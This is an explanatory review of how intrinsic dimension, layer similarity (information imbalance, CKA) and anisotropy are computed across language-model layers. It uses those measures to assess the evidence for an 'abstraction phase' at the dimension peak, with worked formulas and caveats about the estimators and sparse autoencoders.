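# Intrinsic dimension, layer similarity and anisotropy across the depth of language models: do they show an abstraction phase?

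## The question and the background it needs

Intrinsic dimension, layer similarity and anisotropy are measures of the geometry of a language model's internal vectors. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and revises them in a series of steps called layers. In the lowest layers, the vectors mostly record which words came in. Higher up, a simple classifier can use them to tell whether a sentence is grammatical and whether it makes sense. The question is whether the model passes from wording to meaning in a distinct stage within a recognisable range of layers, or whether that stage is an artefact of the tools researchers use to look for it.

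Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, argued for a distinct stage, which they called an abstraction phase. They suggest that knowing where it lies could help engineers decide which layers to retrain for a new task and which to remove. Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, trained dictionaries that break a vector into nameable features. This method relies on assumptions about how a model stores information, and the structure it finds may well reflect those assumptions. The three geometric measurements use no dictionary, so they offer a check on this evidence.

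### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table. Cheng and colleagues studied five openly available models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In all five, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings information to a token's position from other positions in the text. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. The layer adds their outputs to what was already there, so that for the token at position $t$ and layer $\ell$

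$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The running total $h$ is the hidden state, also called the residual-stream vector, a term for which Cheng and colleagues cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because each layer adds its output to $h$, a layer that contributes little leaves the hidden state almost unchanged. We should therefore expect continuity from one layer to the next by default, and a sharp break would need explaining.

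Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because models have different numbers of layers. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 12 is at a relative depth of 0.46 in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, but 0.38 in Llama-3-8B.

In models of this kind, attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. In "The dog chased the cat", the hidden state at "dog" therefore contains no information from "chased the cat" at any layer. Only the hidden state at the final token can contain information from every word. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues use the last-token representation to represent the whole text, as do Schulte and Rügamer (2026) in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*.

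The model computes its next token from the last token's hidden state, so that state has to both summarize the text so far and prepare for the next word. A change halfway through the network could reflect either function. Cheng and colleagues also cut their texts to twenty tokens without regard to where sentences end, so the last token may be a comma or a "the". Another option is to average the hidden states of all the tokens in a text, and at least one research group that did so reached a different conclusion about where meaning forms.

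### Many texts as a cloud of points

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 texts through a model and keeps the last-token representation of each after layer 10. Each representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the texts together form a cloud of 10,000 points. Layer 11 gives another cloud, with the same texts in new places. The researcher can measure the cloud's shape at every layer and plot the result against depth.

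Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. For the hidden states of language models, Cheng and colleagues obtained values on the order of ten, far below 4,096. These values are estimates from a finite sample and may differ from the true intrinsic dimension. Layer similarity measures, roughly, whether texts that are neighbours in one layer are still neighbours in another. Anisotropy is the degree to which the vectors share a direction or vary along only a few directions, though definitions differ and give different results.

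Calculating these quantities requires no information about what the texts are about. This makes them useful as a check, but it also limits them, because we cannot tell from a change in the shape of the cloud alone what that change means.

The cloud of points should also change shape somewhat regardless of what the model does with meaning. Before the first layer, the vector for the last token depends only on that token and, in some models, its position, so texts of equal length that all end in "the" would share a single point. Attention then adds information from the rest of each text, and the points move apart. The cloud may therefore grow more complex in the early layers only because the vectors have begun to include context.

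### Wording and meaning

The sentence "The nurse opened the window and aired the room" illustrates three kinds of information. Surface information is which words occur and how many, for example that the sentence has nine words and that "window" is one of them. Syntactic information is how the words fit together. Swapping two neighbouring words, as in "The nurse the opened window and aired the room", breaks the syntax without changing the list of words or its length. Semantic information is what the sentence describes. Replacing "window" with "sorrow" leaves the sentence grammatical, but it no longer makes sense. Cheng and colleagues treat syntactic and semantic information together as abstract information.

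They test for it with edits of this kind, from a collection that Alexis Conneau and colleagues published in 2018. At each layer they train a small classifier, or probe, on the hidden states. In the two surface tasks, the probe predicts the sentence's length and which of 1,000 given words it contains. In the three abstract tasks, it detects whether two adjacent tokens have been swapped, whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one, and whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order.

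These tests are useful, but they set a low standard for "meaning". A hidden state could reveal the odd word in the nurse sentence just because "sorrow" is improbable there, without representing much of what the sentence describes. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, sets a stricter standard, under which a feature that stands for a meaning should respond to the same content in different wordings and ignore isolated surface cues.

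A second caution is that a model may not discard the words once it has the meaning, although Cheng and colleagues describe it that way. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that hidden states are almost surely lossless, meaning that different inputs practically never produce the same vector and the exact input can in principle be recovered. If so, the words are not literally lost in a shift from wording to meaning. The shift must be a change in which information is easy to extract, whether with a small probe or by looking at which texts lie close together.

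### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features out of many:

$$h \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction in the space of hidden states, $b$ is a constant offset, and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ for the given token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the $z_j$ at zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, with settings that allowed between 80 and 320 to be active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person can name, such as legal vocabulary or Hebrew script.

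The method assumes that a hidden state involves only a few features and that features are directions which add up. The exact assumption depends on the SAE's design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that two common designs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others, while a third needs concepts to differ in angle and to occupy the same number of dimensions. Changing the design can therefore reveal some concepts and hide others. Real models do not always fit these assumptions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, colours and temperatures in curved arrangements, which SAEs tend to split into fragments. They add that an SAE which reconstructs the hidden states well must still preserve the curve, but no single feature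 shows it.

For a question about depth, the most important assumption is that each layer has its own dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports results for one dictionary trained on layer 8 of the small model GPT-2 and applied unchanged to other layers. It leaves 14% of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 30% at layer 7, 77% at layer 4 and 138% at layer 10. At layer 10, using the average hidden state as the prediction would be more accurate than using the dictionary. Researchers therefore usually train a new SAE for every layer and match the features afterwards. For example, in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) pair each feature with the feature in another layer that has the most similar direction, and set the thresholds for a good match separately for each layer.

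An apparent break between two layers can then come from the model, the two separate training runs, or the matching rule. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) describes a sharp shift just after the first layer of GPT-2 small, which would be more convincing if it also appeared without dictionaries. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) avoids the matching by training one SAE on all layers together, but sparsity and additive directions are still built into the method.

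A more basic worry is that an SAE can look successful without having found anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their SAEs at random values, and these SAEs still scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how well the features can be explained, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead, and in many settings the scores again changed little. One difference they found was that the features became less tied to single tokens from layer to layer only in trained models. The trend with depth may therefore be more reliable than the individual features, so it is worth checking by other means.

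### Three claims and three readings

Cheng and colleagues conclude that processing undergoes a "phase transition" rather than refining representations gradually. Their conclusion combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the change is abrupt, that dimension expands during it, and that the model switches to abstract information at the same time.

The weakest claim is that the geometry changes with depth. This is expected, because the last token's representation starts with no context and ends as a prediction of the next token.

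A stronger claim is that the change is abrupt. A curve that rises and falls does not establish this, because it can do so gradually. Cheng and colleagues set the edges of their peak by convention. The peak ends at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, and begins at the last earlier layer whose value is at least as high as at that end point. This rule assigns edges whether the curve changes gradually or abruptly. In most of their models the peak runs from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20 of 32, roughly two fifths of the network, which is a wide span for an abrupt change. Showing abruptness would require a change concentrated in a few layers, preferably the same layers on more than one measure.

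The most interesting claim is that the model shifts from representing the surface form of text to representing its meaning. Geometric measurements alone cannot establish this. Probes or other tests with known answers are also needed, and their results have to change at the same depth as the geometry. The claim could also be true without a sudden change, if meaning became gradually easier to extract over twenty layers. A sudden change could also mark something else, such as the point where the model switches from analysing its input to preparing its output.

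Researchers disagree about how to interpret the dimension measurements. Cheng and colleagues hold that the peak in estimated intrinsic dimension marks the abstraction phase, in which the model first completes a syntactic and semantic analysis of its input. Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Hidden Representations of Large Transformer Models* (2023), hold that the model gathers meaning after the peak, in the layers where dimension falls. Schulte and Rügamer hold that the estimates do not track intrinsic dimension, and that their recurring rise and fall more likely reflects how evenly the variance of the hidden states is spread over linear directions.

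## How dimension, similarity and anisotropy are computed

The dispute over the dimension peak is partly about what the estimators measure. Valeriani and colleagues used the TwoNN estimator, and Cheng and colleagues used its successor, GRIDE. Both use only the distances between neighbouring texts. Other measures use the spread of all the hidden states along straight lines. The same hidden states can score high on a neighbour-based measure and low on a measure of overall spread, so a curve over depth means little unless we know which formula produced it.

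### TwoNN: dimension from two neighbours

Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024. In high dimension, nearly all the volume of a ball centred on a point therefore lies close to the ball's edge, and the point's nearest neighbours are at almost the same distance from it. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to estimate dimension.

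For each text, let $r_1$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ the distance to the second nearest, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Suppose the points around the text scatter at random with a constant density $\rho$ in $d$ dimensions. The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour has volume $v_1 = \omega_d r_1^d$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The shell between the first and second neighbours has volume $v_2 = \omega_d (r_2^d - r_1^d)$. These two volumes behave like waiting times between random arrivals: they are independent, and both follow an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$. Their ratio is

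$$R = \frac{v_2}{v_1} = \mu^d - 1$$

The constant $\omega_d$ has cancelled. The density drops out too, because the ratio of two independent exponential variables with the same rate exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)$, whatever the rate. Hence

$$P(\mu > m) = P(R > m^d - 1) = m^{-d}, \qquad f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1} \quad (\mu \geq 1)$$

The chance that the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first is therefore 83% in two dimensions, 39% in ten and below 1% in fifty.

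To estimate $d$ from $N$ texts, treat their ratios as independent and find the $d$ that makes them most probable. The logarithm of their joint probability is $N \ln d - (d+1)\sum \ln \mu_i$. Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

If five texts have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08, the logarithms of those ratios are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.0198, 0.1823 and 0.0770, which add up to 0.4232. Dividing 5 by 0.4232 gives about 11.8.

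Five texts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the estimator's theoretical 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.8 to 24. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) replaces $N$ with $N-1$ to remove a small upward bias, which lowers the estimate to 9.5. Facco and colleagues originally used a straight-line fit. They sorted the ratios, estimated the share $F$ of ratios up to each value, and plotted $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$, where the slope should equal $d$. On these five ratios, leaving out the largest, the slope is 14.2. With 10,000 texts, the choice between $N$ and $N-1$ no longer matters, and the standard error falls to about 1% of the estimate. That figure assumes the ratios are independent, although texts often share neighbours. Denti and colleagues cite earlier work in which thinning out the shared neighbours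 hardly changed the result.

In practice, the errors that matter come from the shape of the cloud. The derivation assumes constant density only as far as each point's second neighbour, so TwoNN works well on clouds that bend or thin out gradually. Facco and colleagues tested it on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet curled up in three dimensions, and obtained 2.01. A few isolated points can still badly distort the estimate, because their second neighbour may be much farther away than their first. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many such outliers, the estimate was 6.05. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios between these distances raised it to 22.16, while the estimate for a uniform 14-dimensional cube changed only from 14.09 to 13.91. Facco and colleagues therefore dropped the top 10% from then on.

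Noise is a harder problem. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, using a single random number to set each point's position, and then added a little random noise to every coordinate. The true dimension is 1, but TwoNN returned 2.99 because the noise was as large as the distance along the spiral between closest neighbours, and noise spreads points in every available dimension.

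High dimension causes a different error. The average ratio is $d/(d-1)$, or 1.11 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in a hundred, so small variations in density can outweigh the difference between one dimension and another. The number of points needed to fill the cloud evenly also grows exponentially with $d$. Denti and colleagues advise treating high-dimensional estimates as lower bounds, but Facco and colleagues found overestimates for cubes and Gaussian clouds, which they attributed to sharp boundaries. Estimates for hidden states, which are on the order of ten, could therefore be too low or too high.

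At the bottom of the network, texts with the same last token can have identical representations. Their distance to the nearest neighbour is then zero, so $\mu$ is undefined. The leftmost point of an ID profile therefore depends on how the software treats duplicates and deserves little weight.

### GRIDE and the choice of scale

GRIDE, the Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator of Denti and colleagues, looks farther out. In the form that language-model researchers use, it takes the ratio of the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour over the distance to the $k$-th:

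$$\mu_i = \frac{r_{i,2k}}{r_{i,k}}$$

The larger ball contains twice as many neighbours as the smaller one, so at constant density it should have about twice the volume. That means $\mu^d \approx 2$, or $d \approx \ln 2/\ln\mu$. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives the same expression as a shortcut for TwoNN, with $F$ set to one half. The median of the five ratios above is 1.08, which gives $d \approx 9.0$.

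GRIDE uses the full distribution of the ratio:

$$f(\mu) = C_k \; d\,\mu^{-d-1}\,\left[\mu^{-d}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)\right]^{k-1}$$

Here $\mu^{-d}$ is the fraction of the larger ball that the smaller one fills, and $C_k = (2k-1)!/((k-1)!)^2$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At $k=1$ the square bracket has exponent zero, so it and $C_1$ both equal 1, which leaves the TwoNN density, $d\,\mu^{-d-1}$. For larger $k$ no formula gives the best $d$, so a numerical search finds the value that makes the observed ratios most probable.

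A larger $k$ makes each ratio more informative. At $k=1$, the smaller ball is equally likely to fill any fraction of the larger one. At $k=32$, the fraction lies between about 0.38 and 0.62 in roughly 95% of cases. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the distributions for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10, which overlap less as $k$ rises from 1 to 16 and then to 256. But the density must then stay constant out to the $2k$-th neighbour.

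The estimate therefore depends on the choice of $k$. Noise affects it in small neighbourhoods, while curvature and changes in density affect it in large ones. If there is a plateau between the two, a range of $k$ over which the estimate hardly changes, researchers usually take the dimension from there.

Facco and colleagues demonstrated the idea before GRIDE. They placed 50,000 points on a plane, added slight noise in 20 directions, and applied TwoNN to smaller and smaller random subsets. Removing points has a similar effect to raising $k$, since the remaining neighbours lie farther apart. With about 1,000 points, the estimate settled at 2, the dimension of the plane. With more points, it rose because neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect it. With very few, it fell towards 1, because two points always lie on a line.

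Cheng and colleagues ran a scale analysis of this kind for every combination of model and corpus. They computed the estimate with $k$ set to powers of two, then picked by eye one $k$ for all the layers from the range where the estimate was flat. They typically chose 32, so the estimate used neighbours as far as the 64th among 10,000 texts. When they halved or doubled $k$, the curves kept their shape and the values changed little. This is good evidence that the peak does not depend on one particular choice of $k$.

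It is weaker evidence that the height of the peak is right, because a curve can be flat at a wrong value, for example when the sample is too small for the dimension. The same $k$ can also cover different distances at different layers, since the cloud may be dense at one layer and sparse at another. Cheng and colleagues also used different values of $k$ for ordinary text and for control texts with shuffled tokens. For Llama-3-8B on a corpus of novels, they used 32 for ordinary text and 128 for shuffled text. For Mistral-7B on the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books and code, they used 128 and 256. At $k = 256$ the estimator reaches the 512th neighbour, about 5% of the sample, which is a large neighbourhood for a local estimate. Part of the gap in estimated dimension between ordinary and shuffled text could in principle come from the difference in scale, although doubling $k$ had little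 effect in their robustness check.

*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) replaces the choice by eye with a procedure that selects a neighbourhood size for each point separately, and extends it to GRIDE. The plateau method is still in use. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects a $k$ for each model and training checkpoint, and defends GRIDE by its high correlation with TwoNN and with an older maximum-likelihood estimator. That agreement is only modest support, because all three methods assume that the cloud looks flat and evenly filled at close range, and they would share any error that arose if that assumption failed.

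### Information imbalance between two layers

An intrinsic dimension describes one layer at a time. Two layers could both have dimension ten and arrange the texts in entirely different ways. To compare arrangements, Cheng and colleagues use information imbalance, which they take from Aldo Glielmo and colleagues (2022). For two layers $A$ and $B$ and $N$ texts,

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{rank}_B\big(i, a(i)\big)$$

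Here $a(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of text $i$ in layer $A$. The sum adds, over all texts, the rank of $a(i)$ among the neighbours of $i$ in layer $B$, where a rank of 3 means that $a(i)$ is the third-nearest text to $i$. If the arrangement in $A$ is unrelated to the arrangement in $B$, the average rank is $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is 1. If every text has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, $\Delta$ takes its lowest possible value, $2/N$.

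As an example, let $A$ be a plane with points 1 to 4 at (0, 0), (1, 10), (3, 0) and (4, 0). Let $B$ be the line obtained by dropping the second coordinate, so the points sit at 0, 1, 3 and 4.

| Point | Nearest in the plane | Its rank on the line | Nearest on the line | Its rank in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

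The ranks on the line add up to 5, so $\Delta(\text{plane} \to \text{line}) = 2 \times 5/16 = 0.625$. The ranks in the plane add up to 6, so $\Delta(\text{line} \to \text{plane}) = 0.75$. The difference comes from point 1, whose closest neighbour on the line, point 2, is its farthest in the plane. Points that are close in the plane must have similar first coordinates, but points that are close on the line can still be far apart in the second coordinate, which the line drops.

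The measure is therefore directional, which makes it useful for comparing layers. If a later layer keeps some of an earlier layer's information and discards the rest, the earlier layer should predict the later one better than the reverse, a difference that a symmetric score would hide. Because the measure uses only the ranks of the distances, it also allows a fair comparison between point clouds of different dimension or overall size.

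Among 10,000 texts, a $\Delta$ of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in one layer ranks, on average, about 500th in the other, which is far from a perfect match. The same average can result from all neighbours slipping a little or from most staying in place while a few land thousands of ranks away.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two other symmetric measures, neighbourhood overlap and representational similarity analysis, and reported that neither gave interpretable results. Linear CKA gave interpretable results that broadly agreed with information imbalance.

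### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment compares two layers through all pairs of texts, including pairs that lie far apart. Let $X$ be a table of hidden states at one layer, with one row for each of $n$ texts and the average row subtracted, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table at another layer. The table $K = XX^\top$ lists the dot product of every text with every other, and $L = YY^\top$ does the same for the second layer. Linear CKA is then

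$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 for unrelated arrangements to 1 for identical ones.

Rotating a layer's cloud of hidden states does not change its CKA score. A rotation replaces $X$ by $XQ$, where $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix, so $XQQ^\top X^\top$ equals $XX^\top$. Multiplying every hidden state by the same number does not change the score either, because the factor cancels. Stretching the cloud along one direction does change it. A layer that rotated the whole cloud in the residual stream would change every hidden state and move the information to new directions for later layers, but CKA between the clouds before and after the rotation would still be 1.

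Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, use a second form of the formula that shows which parts of a cloud dominate the score. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies most. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance along the $i$-th direction of $X$, and let $u_X^i$ list the positions of the texts along it, scaled to unit length. Then

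$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Each pair of directions counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so high-variance directions dominate the score. Suppose each of two layers has one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1. The texts have the same positions along the high-variance direction in both layers, but the other directions are unrelated across the layers. The numerator is then 10,000 and the denominator 10,099, which gives a score of 0.99, even though the unrelated directions carry about half the variance of each layer.

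Something close to this happened in the image classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues studied, where long runs of consecutive layers had very high CKA with one another and formed bright blocks on a map of all layer pairs. The blocks came from a small group of images, often with the same background colour, whose activations were unusually large and lined up along one direction. In three training runs of one network, leaving out the most extreme 10% of images removed the block entirely, and in one of those runs leaving out 1% was enough. A block on a language model's CKA map needs the same test, with the most extreme inputs left out, before it can count as a phase of processing.

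Small samples also inflate plain CKA. With few texts and many coordinates, the dot product of each text with itself, on the diagonal of the table, is much larger than the others. Both tables then look like the identity matrix and therefore like each other. For two unrelated clouds that spread equally over 4,096 directions, plain CKA is about 0.98 with 100 texts and still about 0.29 with 10,000. The inflation is smaller when the variance lies in fewer directions.

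The debiased version sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the centring. It replaces each sum in the formula with an unbiased estimate of a quantity called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the tables with zero diagonals, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones,

$$\text{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

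and

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{\text{HSIC}_1(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}_1(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}_1(L,L)}}$$

Unrelated layers now score near zero, sometimes slightly below it by chance. Nguyen and colleagues compute the three terms on batches of 256 images and average each term across batches before dividing. Because each term is unbiased, the score converges to the same value whatever the batch size. A few extreme inputs still distort the debiased score, even in large samples.

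### Participation ratio and spectral entropy

The variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ that PCA finds are also the raw material for linear measures of dimension. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is a soft count of directions. If 99 directions each have variance 1, the square of the summed variances is $99^2$ and the sum of the squared variances is 99, so the participation ratio is 99. Adding one direction with variance 100 raises the sum of the variances to 199 and the sum of their squares to 10,099, so the participation ratio falls by 96%, to $39{,}601/10{,}099$, or about 3.9.

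Spectral entropy starts from the share of the total variance along each direction, $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$, and measures how evenly those shares are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is highest when all directions have equal variance. Its exponential, $e^H$, can again serve as a count of directions, and it reacts less violently to a single strong one. A cruder alternative is to count how many directions it takes to reach 99% of the variance. The measures part company on the same two clouds:

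| Measure | 99 directions with variance 1 | The same, plus one with variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with any variance | 99 | 100 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 99 | 99 |
| Exponential of spectral entropy | 99 | 19.7 |
| Participation ratio | 99 | 3.9 |

The clouds also show that linear dimension can be a misleading guide to intrinsic dimension. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, expect linear dimension to be at least as large as intrinsic dimension, because a curved surface needs at least as many straight directions as it has coordinates. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1 but spans two straight directions. Their expectation holds if linear dimension counts every direction with any variance, but it can fail for the participation ratio. A cloud in which 100 coordinates vary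 independently has intrinsic dimension 100, yet its participation ratio is 3.9.

Cheng and Antonello's results show that the choice of dimension measure can matter. They measured how well each layer of a model predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories, and correlated this with the layer's dimension. For Pythia-6.9B, the average correlation was 0.90 with GRIDE, 0.86 with the number of directions needed for 99% of the variance, and −0.05 with the participation ratio. One direction with very large variance in some layers would be enough to produce this difference.

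Finite samples push the participation ratio down. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for a table of $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons that comes from a much larger population of both:

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

A researcher with access to a language model can record every coordinate of a hidden state, so the term for missing neurons drops out and only the number of texts matters. For the cloud with 99 equal directions, 100 texts give a participation ratio of about 50, and 10,000 texts give 98. The error arises because the naive formula multiplies some entries of the table by themselves. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over products of entries from different texts and different neurons. They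 also offer a version that corrects only for the sampling of texts. The estimate is still slightly biased because it is a ratio of two unbiased quantities, but they regard this bias as negligible.

Spectral entropy has the same problem in a milder form. A small sample makes the variances look more unequal than they are, and 100 texts from the cloud with 99 equal directions give an exponential entropy of about 60. Chun and colleagues contrast such global measures with TwoNN, which they describe as insensitive to sample size but sensitive to noise. However, noise can itself make the TwoNN estimate depend on sample size. On Facco and colleagues' noisy plane, the estimate rose with the sample because the extra points exposed the noise.

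### Two definitions of anisotropy

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, use two definitions of anisotropy. One is the share of variance on the first direction, after subtracting the average hidden state:

$$\text{share}_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The other is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i, h_j)$$

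A high variance share means that the texts' vectors differ from one another mainly along a single line. If the mean cosine is high, the vectors all point roughly the same way from the origin, but this does not show how they differ.

The 99-direction cloud shows that variance share and mean cosine can change independently. Centred on the origin, the cloud has a variance share of 1.0% and a mean cosine of 0. Adding the direction with variance 100 raises the variance share to 50.3%, but the mean cosine stays at 0 because as many vectors point one way along the new direction as the other. Adding the same fixed vector, of length 30, to every hidden state in the original cloud instead leaves the distances between texts unchanged and the variance share at 1.0%, but raises the mean cosine to about 0.90.

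The effect of that fixed vector depends on centring. Subtracting the average hidden state first would bring the mean cosine back to about 0. Applying the variance formula without subtracting it would give a share of about 0.90, because the fixed vector would be counted as a direction of variation. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore examined the effect of centring on both measures. A published value of "anisotropy" is hard to interpret without knowing both the formula and whether the average was subtracted.

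High anisotropy also does not imply low intrinsic dimension. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, computed both for Huginn-3.5B, a model that reasons by passing its hidden states repeatedly through the same block. On grade-school mathematics and Python problems, the states that led to correct answers had higher anisotropy and higher intrinsic dimension than those that led to wrong ones. Both can be high because one direction can dominate the overall variance while close neighbours still differ slightly in many others. The states that led to correct answers also had higher entropy but lower effective rank. The exponential of spectral entropy is also called effective rank and would rise with entropy, so these two scores presumably come from different calculations.

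With few texts, the estimated variance share is too high. For the cloud with 99 equal directions, the true share is 1.0%, but the estimate is nearly 4% with 100 texts and 1.2% with 10,000. Without centring, the mean cosine doesn't have this bias, because it is an average over pairs. In the table below, $N$ is the number of texts.

| Measure | What it measures | Local or global | Linear? | Known bias with finite samples |
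|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Independent coordinates at the distance of the second neighbour | Local | No | Too high with noise or sharp boundaries; often too low in high dimension |
| GRIDE | Independent coordinates at the distance of the $2k$-th neighbour | Local, less so as $k$ grows | No | Noise matters less as $k$ grows, curvature and uneven density more |
| Information imbalance | How one layer's nearest neighbours rank in another layer | Local in the first layer, global in the second | No | Cannot fall below $2/N$ |
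| Linear CKA | Match between two layers' dot products over all pairs of texts | Global | Yes | Too high with few texts; the debiased version removes nearly all of this |
| Participation ratio | Soft count of directions, weighted towards the strongest | Global | Yes | Too low, by roughly $1/N$ in its reciprocal |
| Spectral entropy | How evenly variance is spread over directions | Global | Yes | Too low; cannot exceed $\ln(N-1)$ after centring |
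| Share of variance on the first direction | How far one line accounts for the differences between texts | Global | Yes | Too high |
| Mean cosine similarity | How far vectors point the same way from the origin | Global | Uses angles only | None without centring; slightly below zero after it |

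## The case for an abstraction phase at the dimension peak

Cheng and colleagues base their case for an abstraction phase on the dimension peak, other measurements that change at about the same depth, and two controls in which the peak shrinks or disappears.

### The peak and where it starts

They tested OPT-6.7B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on Bookcorpus (novels in lower case), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile. From each corpus they drew 50,000 different 20-token texts and divided them into five sets of 10,000. They ran GRIDE on each set separately to see how much a curve depended on the particular texts. They also repeated the Pile experiment for Pythia and OPT with 128-token texts and got very similar results, so the peak does not depend on the texts being so short.

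All five models had a clear peak, from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of them and from about layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT. Each model also had a second rise near the output, which Cheng and colleagues did not analyse. This rise was lower than the first peak except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. The novels gave lower estimates than the other two corpora in every model, but the peak started at nearly the same layer on all three. Two other Pythia models, with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, had a similar profile on WikiText, and the peak was higher in larger models.

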